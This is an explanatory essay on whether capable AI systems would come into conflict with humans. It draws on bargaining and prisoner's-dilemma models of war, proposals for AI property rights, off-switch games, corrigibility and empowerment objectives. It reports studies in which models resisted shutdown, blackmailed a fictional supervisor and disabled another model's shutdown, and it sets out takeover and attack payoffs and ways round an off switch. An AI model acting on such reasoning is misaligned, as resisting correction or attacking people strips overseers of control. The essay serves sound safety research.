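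In the model, the two sides can avoid war by agreeing to terms that reflect their relative strength. If the AI's chance of winning is 0.9, it can expect 0.8 from a war and the human can expect nothing, so the deals that both prefer to war leave the human between 0 and 0.2. Anything that makes the AI stronger in a fight also makes the human's terms worse, so the two still compete over options and resources even when bargaining prevents the destruction of a war.

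Goldstein nevertheless thinks that AIs with roughly human-level abilities could well go to war with humans. He argues that the conditions that let rival states strike deals will probably be missing.

### Disagreement about the odds

The range of acceptable deals disappears if both sides are too optimistic about winning. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and will take nothing below 0.5, while the human puts the AI's chance at 0.3 and their own at 0.7. After subtracting their 0.1 cost of war, the human expects 0.6 from fighting and won't accept less. The two demands add up to 1.1, so no division satisfies both. This happens whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 by more than 0.2, the total cost of the war.

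Goldstein expects large errors in estimates of who would win a war between humans and AIs. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Researchers also have little insight into how an AI will pursue its goals. Uncertainty alone wouldn't prevent a deal if both sides shared it, but Goldstein thinks people will be overconfident because many will go on seeing AI as a docile tool. Each side also has a reason to bluff, and bluffs are harder to detect when neither side can measure the other's abilities. He recommends better tests of AI capabilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games.

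### A stronger AI tomorrow

Two parties who agree on today's odds can still fight if those odds are about to change. Suppose the AI's chance of winning a war is 0.6 today and will be 0.9 afterwards, and the parties divide a new unit in every period. A war decides who holds the stock from then on, and its damage is permanent, so each side loses 0.1 in every period.

In later periods the AI could get 0.8 by fighting, so the human can expect at most 0.2. By fighting today, the human can expect 0.3 now and 0.3 in every later period. Suppose the AI offers the whole stock today to avoid war. Over today and N later periods, the human would then get at most 1 + 0.2N, compared with 0.3 + 0.3N from war. War is better for the human once N is greater than 7. If the human discounts the future and there is no last period, war is better when the discount factor γ is above 7/8.

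Both sides would do better if the AI could commit to giving the human 0.4 in every later period. But once the AI is stronger, nothing makes it keep that promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can cause a war even when both sides know all the facts.

A sudden shift in power leads to war only if it is larger than the total losses from fighting. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 0.8, the human could expect up to 0.3 in later periods, the same as from fighting today. This is why Goldstein's proposal to cap increases in AI capabilities makes sense. He also cites work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties can often avoid war during a gradual shift by bargaining, though the human's share would still shrink.

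Goldstein expects the shift in power to be fast. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may speed up AI development. He compares the danger to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Some deals would themselves shift power. An AI that accepts a working off switch becomes weaker in every later dispute, as do people who let it improve itself, so compromise on either point is hard.

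### Keeping a war small

Goldstein still worries that a war between humans and AIs would have no natural limits. He models the choice of how to fight as a game. If both sides limit the war, each gets 0.4, and if both wage total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if the other side is at least 50% likely to show restraint too.

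Human enemies often limit a war without negotiating, because they recognise the same stopping points, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. They tend to work when both sides have something similar to protect. An AI may have no civilians or cities, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving the two sides similar things to protect, for example by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster.

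A lack of focal points for limiting a war would mainly make the war more destructive. In the bargaining model, the prospect of a more destructive war widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting, which gives two well-informed parties more reason to avoid war.

### Whether smarter agents would bargain better

A very capable AI might solve some of these problems in ways that people can't. Jesse Clifton considers this possibility in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving advanced AI. An AI could let its rival inspect copies of it until the rival understood its intentions. Two AIs could also build a successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty.

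Clifton gives several reasons why this might not be enough. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can make themselves transparent, and building a transparent successor could delay them while a rival gets ahead. Some facts about an agent's willingness to fight may also be too complex to verify.

Strong commitments can cause a war. In the first example, any share for the AI between 0.5 and 0.7 was better than war for both sides. Suppose the AI commits to accepting no less than 0.65, while the human independently commits to accepting no less than 0.45. Each demand would be acceptable alone, but they add up to 1.1. If both sides keep their word, they go to war, even though both know the odds and neither wanted to fight. Clifton suggests backup procedures for settling incompatible commitments, but warns that more credible commitments could also encourage threats.

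Spite makes deals harder to reach. If the AI values a loss to the human as much as an equal gain to itself, it will accept no less than 0.6, which halves the range of possible deals. Clifton notes that training could produce such spite by rewarding agents for doing better than their opponents. An AI with an independent goal has no general reason to want the human to lose, so it is easier to bargain with than a spiteful one.

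### A prisoner's dilemma under current law

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein look for a way to get humans and AIs to keep their deals with each other. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that current law makes the commitment problem worse because it treats an AI as its owner's property. If the AI spends computing time on a goal the owner doesn't share, the owner loses that time and so has a strong incentive to retrain or replace the AI. This applies even to an AI with a harmless goal, such as finding prime numbers. The AI in turn has an incentive to stop the owner, and anyone who would help the owner, from interfering.

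They model this as a game in which each side can either attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. For a human, shutting down or retraining the AI counts as an attack. In the table, the AI's payoff comes first.

| | Human attacks | Human ignores |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

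If the human attacks, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring. If the human ignores the AI, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring. Attacking is therefore the AI's better move either way, and since the payoffs are symmetric, it is also the human's. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had ignored the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

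Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. An agreement not to attack doesn't help either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

The payoffs are illustrative, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation. Their choice of the prisoner's dilemma assumes that a surprise attack yields more than peace. If a successful attack yielded only 2,500 because it destroyed so much, each side would do best to ignore an opponent that ignored it, and peace could last. The case for AI rights is strongest if the prisoner's dilemma is the right model.

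### Why a right not to be shut down is too little

Protecting AIs from shutdown may not remove their reason to attack. Salib and Goldstein consider a law that forbids people from deleting an AI or changing its goals, but lets its owner keep it working on the owner's projects. Under this law, the human can ignore the AI or exploit it, and the AI can attack or obey. The AI's payoff is again listed first.

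| | Human exploits | Human ignores |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The human does better by exploiting the AI whatever the AI does. When exploited, the AI prefers obeying, which is worth 1,500, to attacking, which is worth 1,000. The result is peaceful, but if the human left the AI alone instead, the AI would gain by attacking.

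The arrangement is also fragile. Compared with the first game, the law moves 1,500 from the human to an AI that doesn't resist. The transfer has to be more than 1,000 to keep the AI from attacking, and less than 2,000 to keep the human from preferring to ignore the AI. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the upper limit would drop to 999, and no transfer would satisfy both conditions.

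Salib and Goldstein also object that the AI would have little reason to trust such a law. Every benefit the law gives the AI takes something from people, so people would be tempted to repeal it. The temptation would grow if they expected the AI to become stronger, as in the example of the shift in power.

### Small deals that repeat

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Corporations already have these rights, and they also pursue goals that others don't have to share. Contracts would let an AI trade with people, for instance by inventing a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue would protect it from people who might otherwise get better terms by threatening to destroy it.

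A single sale without enforceable contracts is another small prisoner's dilemma, since each side would rather take what it was promised and give nothing. Salib and Goldstein assign 3 to each side if both perform and 1 to each if neither does. If only one side cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If a court can award damages, the cheater gets only 2, so both sides prefer to perform.

A gain of 3 per deal is far less than the 5,000 from a surprise attack, but the parties can trade repeatedly, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001, so continued trade is worth more than an attack if both expect to trade at least that long. Unlike the right against shutdown, trade does not benefit the AI at the human's expense, so people have their own reason to keep the law in place.

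Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and write that including it would generally just require more deals. That holds only for extremely patient agents. If trade brings in 3 per round forever, its present value is 3/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This exceeds the attack's payoff of 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. At γ = 0.99, the longest planning horizon in Harris and Suo's grid experiments, all future trade is worth 300. To outweigh an attack, each round of trade would have to bring in more than 50, or 1% of the attack's payoff.

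Salib and Goldstein also assume that an attacker loses its earlier earnings. An appendix describes a three-round game in which each deal brings in 4 and a surprise attack brings in 10. Three deals bring in 12, which is more than the attack. But if the AI could keep the 8 from two deals and attack in the third round, it would have 18. Salib and Goldstein say elsewhere that trade keeps the peace only if the game has no fixed last round. Without a fixed last round, a patient AI always has more future trade to lose, whatever it has already saved.

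Even when trade is worth more than an attack, both sides have to trust each other, because an AI that expects an attack still does better by attacking first. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, the AI does better by trading only if the chance that the human will trade too is at least one half. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, before AIs are dangerous. People would then be giving up something they could have kept by force, which would be a credible sign that they meant to cooperate.

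Some evidence links trade with peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these studies are about people, who differ from each other far less than a person might differ from a very capable AI.

### What people could still sell

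Trade protects people only while they have something to offer. They could sell land or materials, but once the AI had bought what it wanted, it would need another reason to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein think human labour could be that reason, even if AIs became better than people at every job.

The argument for trade relies on comparative advantage, which depends on what a worker gives up by doing a job. In one example, Alice is a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her tax return in half an hour. Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty. An AI might likewise hire people to look after its servers so that it could use its resources for something it valued more.

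An AI can copy itself, so it won't be short of time as Alice is. It might be short of computer chips or energy, and the argument for trade depends on which. Suppose that steering a robot to repair a server takes two hours of chip time and one kilowatt-hour. A person needs no chip time but uses ten kilowatt-hours to live through a working day. If chips are scarce and energy is plentiful, hiring the person is worthwhile because it frees two hours of chip time and uses only nine more kilowatt-hours. If energy is scarce, hiring the person wastes those nine kilowatt-hours. Salib and Goldstein accept that in this case the AI would have a strong incentive to take the world's energy for itself and let people starve.

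They think more capable AIs might ease the problem, for example by building fusion reactors that make energy plentiful. But a more capable AI might also find ways to do without people. If it learned to steer the robot with one minute of chip time, the most it would pay for the repair would fall to 1/120 of the earlier amount. Comparative advantage implies that some trade can benefit both sides, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on.

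### When taking pays better than trading

Comparative advantage explains why an AI might prefer trading with people to leaving them alone. A much stronger AI also has the option of taking what they own. The bargaining model can include both if war puts an end to trade. The largest share of the stock that people can keep in peace is then

the human's chance of winning + the AI's cost of fighting + the value of the trade to the AI

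In the original example, people could keep at most 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 of the stock without trade. Now suppose the AI would win with probability 0.99 at a cost of 0.01. Without trade, people can then keep at most 0.02. If they hold 0.3, the AI will leave it to them only if trading with them is worth at least 0.28 to it, nearly as much as everything they own.

Salib and Goldstein concede that rights can't protect people from an AI that can win while losing almost nothing and has little use for trade. They argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful for this to be true, partly because people about to lose could destroy what it wanted. They suggest preparing a system that would cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would hurt AIs more than people. Even an unreliable off switch would increase what an AI could expect to lose by fighting. They also want people to develop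 skills that complement those of AIs, which would make trade more valuable.

### Rights that make the AI stronger

Property rights could themselves produce such an AI. A reader asked in the discussion under *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a forum post on the article, whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. A co-author of the article replied that this depends on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods. He added that sectors where productivity grows slowly can grow as a share of the economy, as they did when manufacturing became more efficient. This is a reason to expect that people could still earn an income, but it doesn't show that they would keep much of the world's property or power.

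Salib and Goldstein say that rights would increase the danger if an AI of moderate power used its earnings to become so strong that it no longer feared or needed people. They still expect rights to reduce the overall risk, because in their model such an AI would attack immediately if it had no rights. This is the weakest step in their argument for anyone who doubts that AIs seek power by default. If an AI would have left people alone anyway, giving it property doesn't prevent a conflict and makes the AI more capable if one occurs.

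They also play down the danger of granting rights too early, since people would probably unite to override those rights if AIs did something frightening. But an AI that knows this has less reason to trust the rights. A rule that revokes AIs' rights only after an attack could deter attacks, but a rule that lets people revoke them whenever they feel threatened would bring back the commitment problem.

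Another proposal relies less on human labour. In the AXRP podcast episode *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Guive Assadi argues that AIs should be free to refuse work, earn wages and own stocks, bonds or land. He contrasts this with Salib and Goldstein's picture, in which AIs still want to employ people, for example to maintain data centres. If people have no work to offer, their safety has to rest on something else. AIs that own property might want their ownership to be secure, and so see any seizure of human property as a threat to their own. This would protect people only while AIs could not set up a system that protected just their own property.

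Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AIs rights to self-improvement, unsupervised copying and comprehensive privacy, and suggest forbidding them to use their wealth to buy weapons or political influence. Being able to sell a vaccine gives an AI more to lose from a war, but being able to multiply secretly improves its chance of winning. On their account, a human who expects to trade with an AI should welcome some of its options and still try to restrict others.

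## The case for changing the AI's goals rather than its options

Contracts and legal rights for AIs try to make peace worth more than a fight without changing an AI's goal. A developer who can still shape that goal can also reduce the conflict by bringing it closer to the human's. On Harris and Suo's nine-cell board, the POWER correlation α rose to zero at a reward correlation β of about 0.2, and in the one-step game with the cleaning robot, the human gained from the AI's second move once β was above 0.3. A person should therefore welcome the options of an AI that shares enough of their goal. Such an AI may also be willing to give up some options, including the one that worries people most, the ability to ignore an off switch.

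### A robot that asks first

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this choice with one human and one robot. The robot is considering a single action that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot only has probabilities for it. The game has three steps:

1. The robot acts immediately and bypasses the off switch, switches itself off, or announces its plan and waits.
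2. If the robot waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
3. Both receive U if the action happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Because of the last rule, the two have identical goals, even though the robot isn't sure what its goal is.

Suppose a robot's action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. If the robot acts immediately, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, the human approves the action only when it is worth +1, so the expected value is 0.6. The robot does best by leaving the decision to the human, who knows whether the action is worth +1 or −1.

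Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If a good action is worth 1, a bad one −1, and no action 0, a robot that is 99% sure the action is good can expect 0.98 from acting and 0.99 from waiting. It would therefore stop asking if asking reduced its payoff by more than 0.01.

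Giving a robot like this more options is good for the human. An extra proposal can't hurt a person who judges proposals correctly and has the final say, and it can raise their expected payoff. Suppose the robot can propose two actions instead of one, each with an independent 60% chance of being good, and the human can pick either one or neither. The chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, so the human's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.84.

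### The same game with an independent goal

If the robot has its own goal and gets a reward of 1 whenever the action happens, regardless of the action's value to the human, the human still approves 60% of the time.

| The robot's choice | Payoff if it shares the human's goal | Payoff if its goal is independent |
|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 0.2 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 0.6 | 0.6 |

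Waiting is worth 0.6 in both cases, but the robot with the independent goal can get 1 by bypassing the switch. It learns nothing about its own goal from a veto, so waiting only adds a 40% chance of losing its payoff.

Making this robot unsure of its own goal doesn't give it a reason to defer. Suppose the action is worth +1 to the robot with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, independently of what the human gets. Acting is then worth 0.2 on average. If the human allows the action with probability 0.6, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a veto unrelated to the robot's payoff to a lightning strike. Waiting for such a decision can never beat the better of the robot's other two choices. The robot has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain about something the human knows.

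Partial agreement can be enough. Suppose the robot's payoff is the same as the human's with probability β and independent of it otherwise, and the robot can't tell which. If the action is good with probability p, where p is more than one half, acting is worth 2p − 1. Waiting is worth p if the payoffs match and p(2p − 1) if they don't. The robot therefore prefers to wait when

β > (2p − 1)/(2p)

For p = 0.6, the robot waits if β is above 1/6. For p = 0.9, β has to be above 0.44, and the threshold approaches one half as p approaches 1. So a developer could get a robot that defers without copying the human's goal perfectly, but a more confident robot's goal has to agree more closely with the human's. This assumes the robot thinks its goal might be the human's. A robot that knows its goal is unrelated won't wait, however small the chance of a veto.

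### Humans who make mistakes

Suppose the human in the original example makes the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting is then worth 0.6 − e, and the robot that shares the human's goal defers only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 90% sure that the action is good, e has to be below 0.1. In this example, the robot defers only to a human who is wrong less often than it is.

Sometimes that is what people would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

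advantage of waiting = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human approves an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and a correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. Waiting is more attractive if the robot is very uncertain and the human's approval depends strongly on what the action is worth. The subtracted term is the loss the robot would expect if corrections came at random.

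A developer could try to get more deference by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but the robot would then be worse at picking actions to propose. In the simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra deference also reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, which is a problem for using this method on very capable systems.

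Deference can also fail in other ways. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) disputes the claim that uncertain AIs always defer, arguing that an AI might not value learning, or might not be certain that deferring would teach it people's actual preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Carey that an AI with wrong assumptions about the human's values or rationality can resist correction even within this framework. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves point out that the human is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot could find out U by reading the human's emails, it could disable the switch, read them and act only when U was positive. That would be worth 0.6, more than 0.6 − e.

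### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

A person who never makes mistakes can still lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the shared payoff and the rational human, but let each side see only part of the situation. In one of their examples, an AI has some code that would delete files on a person's computer. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the AI knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

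| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person does best to approve only when the computer runs the new version, which gives an expected payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. Both do better if the AI asks only about new code, which could crash the computer, and runs old code without asking, since old code at worst fails harmlessly. This plan has an expected payoff of 7/4, although the AI bypasses the person half the time.

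Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the AI knows. But they also show that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a person who sees only the first digit of the version number gets the best result when the AI always asks. If the person sees the whole number, the best plan is for the AI to run one type of code without asking, which raises the expected payoff from 1 to 4/3. They also construct games in which giving the AI one more possible message to send takes it from always asking to almost never asking.

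Full communication does solve the problem. If the AI can tell the person everything it has seen, it can leave every decision to them, and the payoff in the file example rises to 2.

These games are defined so that the AI bypasses the person only when that serves their shared payoff. The danger is that a real person can't tell which game they are in. If someone finds that an AI ran code without permission, the AI may have shared their goal and known more than they did, or it may have had an unrelated goal. Garber and colleagues add that a payoff function may leave out some of what a person cares about, so the person could reject even the best plan for that payoff.

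### Adding deference to an existing goal

These difficulties arise because the AI defers only if deference is useful for its goals. A developer could instead try to make accepting correction part of the goal, whatever else the AI wants. Researchers call an AI that accepts correction or shutdown "corrigible". Soares and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2015, tried to modify an arbitrary goal so that the AI would respect an off switch. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that work at best produced an AI that was indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

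*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a different modification, meant to produce an AI that shuts down on command and neither prevents nor causes the command, but otherwise pursues its original goal. If this works, it would apply to an AI with an independent goal, which has no incentive to defer in the off-switch game. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether these are always the right requirements. People might want an AI to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to a catastrophe, and may want different behaviour in different circumstances.

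A corrigible AI with an unrelated goal could still stand in someone's way until they told it to stop. In the warehouse, it would keep counting boxes in the aisle.

### Rewarding an AI for what people can do

Another approach is to make people's options part of the AI's final goals. Several groups have trained assistants to maximise a person's empowerment, a measure of how much the person's actions influence what happens next. This method is appealing because the assistant doesn't have to work out the person's goal. Opening a door, for example, helps a person with almost any goal on the other side.

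Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, use a measure that is closer to POWER because it counts the goals a person could achieve. If V is the probability that a person would achieve a particular goal, given how the person and the AI would actually behave, the person's power is

W = log₂ Σ V²

The sum runs over all the goals the person might have. Someone who can choose between k goals and achieve any of them for certain has log₂ k bits of power, so two such goals give one bit. Squaring V gives more weight to reliable results, so a person who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

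One test of rewarding an AI for human power used a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated human from a target cell. The AI didn't know which cell the human wanted. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the way. Harris and Suo's far-sighted AI gained from being able to trap the human in a corridor, whereas an AI rewarded for human power would lose reward by trapping the human. The test was very small, though, with one human, one door and an AI that worked from a table of values.

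An AI with this objective also has reason to restrict itself. Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that, in a simple setting, the AI would do best to commit in advance to how it will behave. A person who knows how the AI will respond can plan better and so achieve more goals, as in the one-step game with the cleaning robot.

Instead of overriding people who make mistakes, this AI can also check that they meant what they said. Suppose someone gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, each exchange takes one step, and γ is 0.99. Under the formula in the 2026 paper, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.891 if the AI obeys immediately and 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once. Asking twice lowers it slightly, to 0.958, because the delays and mistaken answers add up.

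### Problems with maximising human power

An AI that aims to make people more powerful has a reason to keep itself running as a means to that goal. Heitzig and Potham considered an AI with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. In most cases, it would leave the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It might disable the pause button as well if it thought its help was valuable enough. If people wanted to destroy the AI because its measure of human power was wrong, it would already have used that measure to decide to disable the destroy button.

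The AI could also gain power over people without trying to. Heitzig and Potham give the example of an AI that does research and shares all its findings, some of which only it can understand. People gain power, but the AI gains more. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the AI might mislead people about each other's behaviour if false beliefs would help those people achieve more. They ask for independent attempts to break the method, and deliberately have the AI maximise the measure imperfectly in case the measure misses something important. The forum post *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* similarly warns that formal measures of power aren't necessarily suitable targets for an AI to optimise.

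With several people, someone also has to decide how to add up their power. Heitzig and Potham score a situation by

−Σ 2^(−ξW)

where the sum runs over people and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. In the 2025 paper they set ξ to 1. If two people have one bit each, their score is −½ − ½ = −1. If the AI takes away one person's only choice, that person alone contributes −1, so no gain for the other can make up for it. But with three people, large gains for two of them can make up for the third losing everything. The 2026 paper gives the general condition, which is that 2^ξ must be at least the number of people, counting the one who loses. Protecting one person's last choice against gains for a million others would take a ξ of about 20.

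### Helping one person at another's expense

Making an AI share one person's goal does not help someone else whose goal is different. An assistant that is perfectly loyal to its user may still have a goal that is independent of a bystander's.

Yang and colleagues compared assistants that maximised the user's empowerment with assistants that inferred the user's goal and helped achieve it. They tested both kinds on 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

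| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant that worked towards the user's actual goal did the most damage once it could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment-maximising assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's prospects, so it had less reason to stop the bystander's movements.

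Some of the harm came from doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box but didn't, because the user's target never appeared in that corner. In another layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's target for the rest of the run.

Yang and colleagues then tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer targets. Changing the AI's goal shifted some of the harm from the bystander to the user, and Yang and colleagues say there is no objectively correct way to weigh one against the other.

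### Why agents with the same goal limit each other

Even an AI with exactly the right goal for everyone could break down or act on bad information. Li and Dennis (2024), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, propose limiting agents' power in a cooperating team. They argue that this can help the team tolerate faults and work with unfamiliar teammates.

For example, suppose one agent can run a power plant alone and produce 10 units of value a day, but would cause 90 units of damage if it malfunctioned. Requiring a second agent to approve each step reduces output to 9 units a day and turns a malfunction into a day with no output. If the first agent malfunctions with probability q, the expected daily value is 10 − 100q without the check and 9(1 − q) with it, assuming the second agent works properly. The check is worthwhile once q is above 1/91, or about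 1.1%, even though the two agents have the same goals.

Missing information has a similar effect. If the AI in the file-deletion example made every decision alone, it would run only the old code, and the expected payoff would be ½. If the person made every decision without hearing from the AI, the payoff would be 1. If the person and the AI divide the decisions between them, the payoff is 7/4.

A developer also can't be sure that training has given an AI the intended goal. Say there is a 10% chance that the robot in the off-switch game has the independent goal and will bypass any switch it can. The human can then expect 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56 if the robot can disable the switch, and 0.6 if it can't. If the robot shares the human's goal, removing its ability to disable the switch doesn't change the human's result, because the robot would have waited anyway.

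This holds as long as the human makes the wrong decision less than 40% of the time. If the action had a 99% chance of being good, the human's error rate would have to be below 1%. With a higher error rate, a switch that the robot couldn't disable would leave the human worse off on average, whichever goal the robot had.

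## What current AI systems do

Researchers cannot yet read an AI's goal directly, so they look for behaviour that would reveal one. Most of their tests use language models, which learn to predict text and are then trained to follow instructions. A language model with tools for running commands or sending messages can act as an agent. Since 2025, researchers have seen such agents avoid shutdown, take forbidden resources and blackmail fictional people.

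An example must meet four conditions to count as the kind of conflict Harris and Suo found on their boards. The AI's goal must be independent of the human's, the AI must gain or keep options or resources, doing so must be a means to the AI's task, and a human must lose as a result.

| Evidence | Independent goal? | What the AI gained or kept | Did a human lose? | A means to its task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
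| Shutdown warning during a maths task | No, the user set the task | Running time | Only control over a test | Yes |
| Blackmail of a supervisor who plans a shutdown | Unclear | Continued operation | Only a fictional supervisor | In some versions |
| Protecting another model from shutdown | Unclear | The other model's running time | Only control over a test | No obvious link |
| Office tasks with a forbidden shortcut | No, the user set the task | Credits, accounts or running time | Only a simulated company | Yes |
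| Survival game with a hospital power grid | Yes, but the experimenters chose it | Electricity | Only fictional patients | Only when power was scarce |
| Starving agents on a grid | Nobody set a goal | Another agent's energy | No human took part | There was no task |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Partly | Access and information | Yes, a real company | Apparently |

No example clearly meets all four conditions. The survival game comes closest, but its victims are fictional. The break-in is the only case with a real victim, and it began with tasks the developer had set.

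### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

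An instruction to comply with shutdown requests cut the rate of shutdown resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the researchers added that the instruction applied even if shutdown interfered with the current task. Its rate fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

One explanation for models resisting shutdown is that their instructions conflict. The user asks for answers and also for a shutdown that would prevent them, without saying which matters more. A Google DeepMind team made the priority clear and told three leading models that they could allow the shutdown by asking for the next problem. All three complied, even when the team said it would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. Grok 4, the model that resisted most, was not one of the three, so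 this does not show that the clearer instructions would work on it.

Thorstad adds that the problem was largely with one model out of thirteen, and that most of the results for the others could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This understates the resistance of o3 and GPT-5, which resisted in most runs unless instructed not to.

Conflicting instructions explain where the model's goal came from, which is consistent with the model staying on only as a means to that goal. A model that avoids shutdown to finish the user's maths problems is behaving as Omohundro predicted his chess robot would. But the user supplied the goal and could override it with a clearer instruction. An AI with an independent goal wouldn't have that reason to give way, like the robot in the off-switch game that gained nothing by waiting for a human.

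Anthropic's agentic misalignment study (2025) is harder to explain by conflicting instructions. In one test, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The forum post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* applies the conflicting-instructions explanation to these tests too. But it also reports that models sometimes resorted to blackmail when the only pressure was the threat of replacement, and that explicit warnings against harmful behaviour did not stop them. Both findings fit the explanation poorly.

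Prompt wording matters in other tests too. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that scheming or sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared once prompts stopped stressing the importance of the model's goal. Companies rarely use such language. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz left that language out of their prompts and still found that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of another model in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of friendly interaction. Protecting the other model had no obvious use for any task, so behaviour that looks like self-preservation can appear where the standard argument about useful means doesn't predict it.

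### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Several teams reported that their animals could form new sentences in sign language. One of the researchers, Herb Terrace, later reviewed recordings of his own chimp and found that its trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

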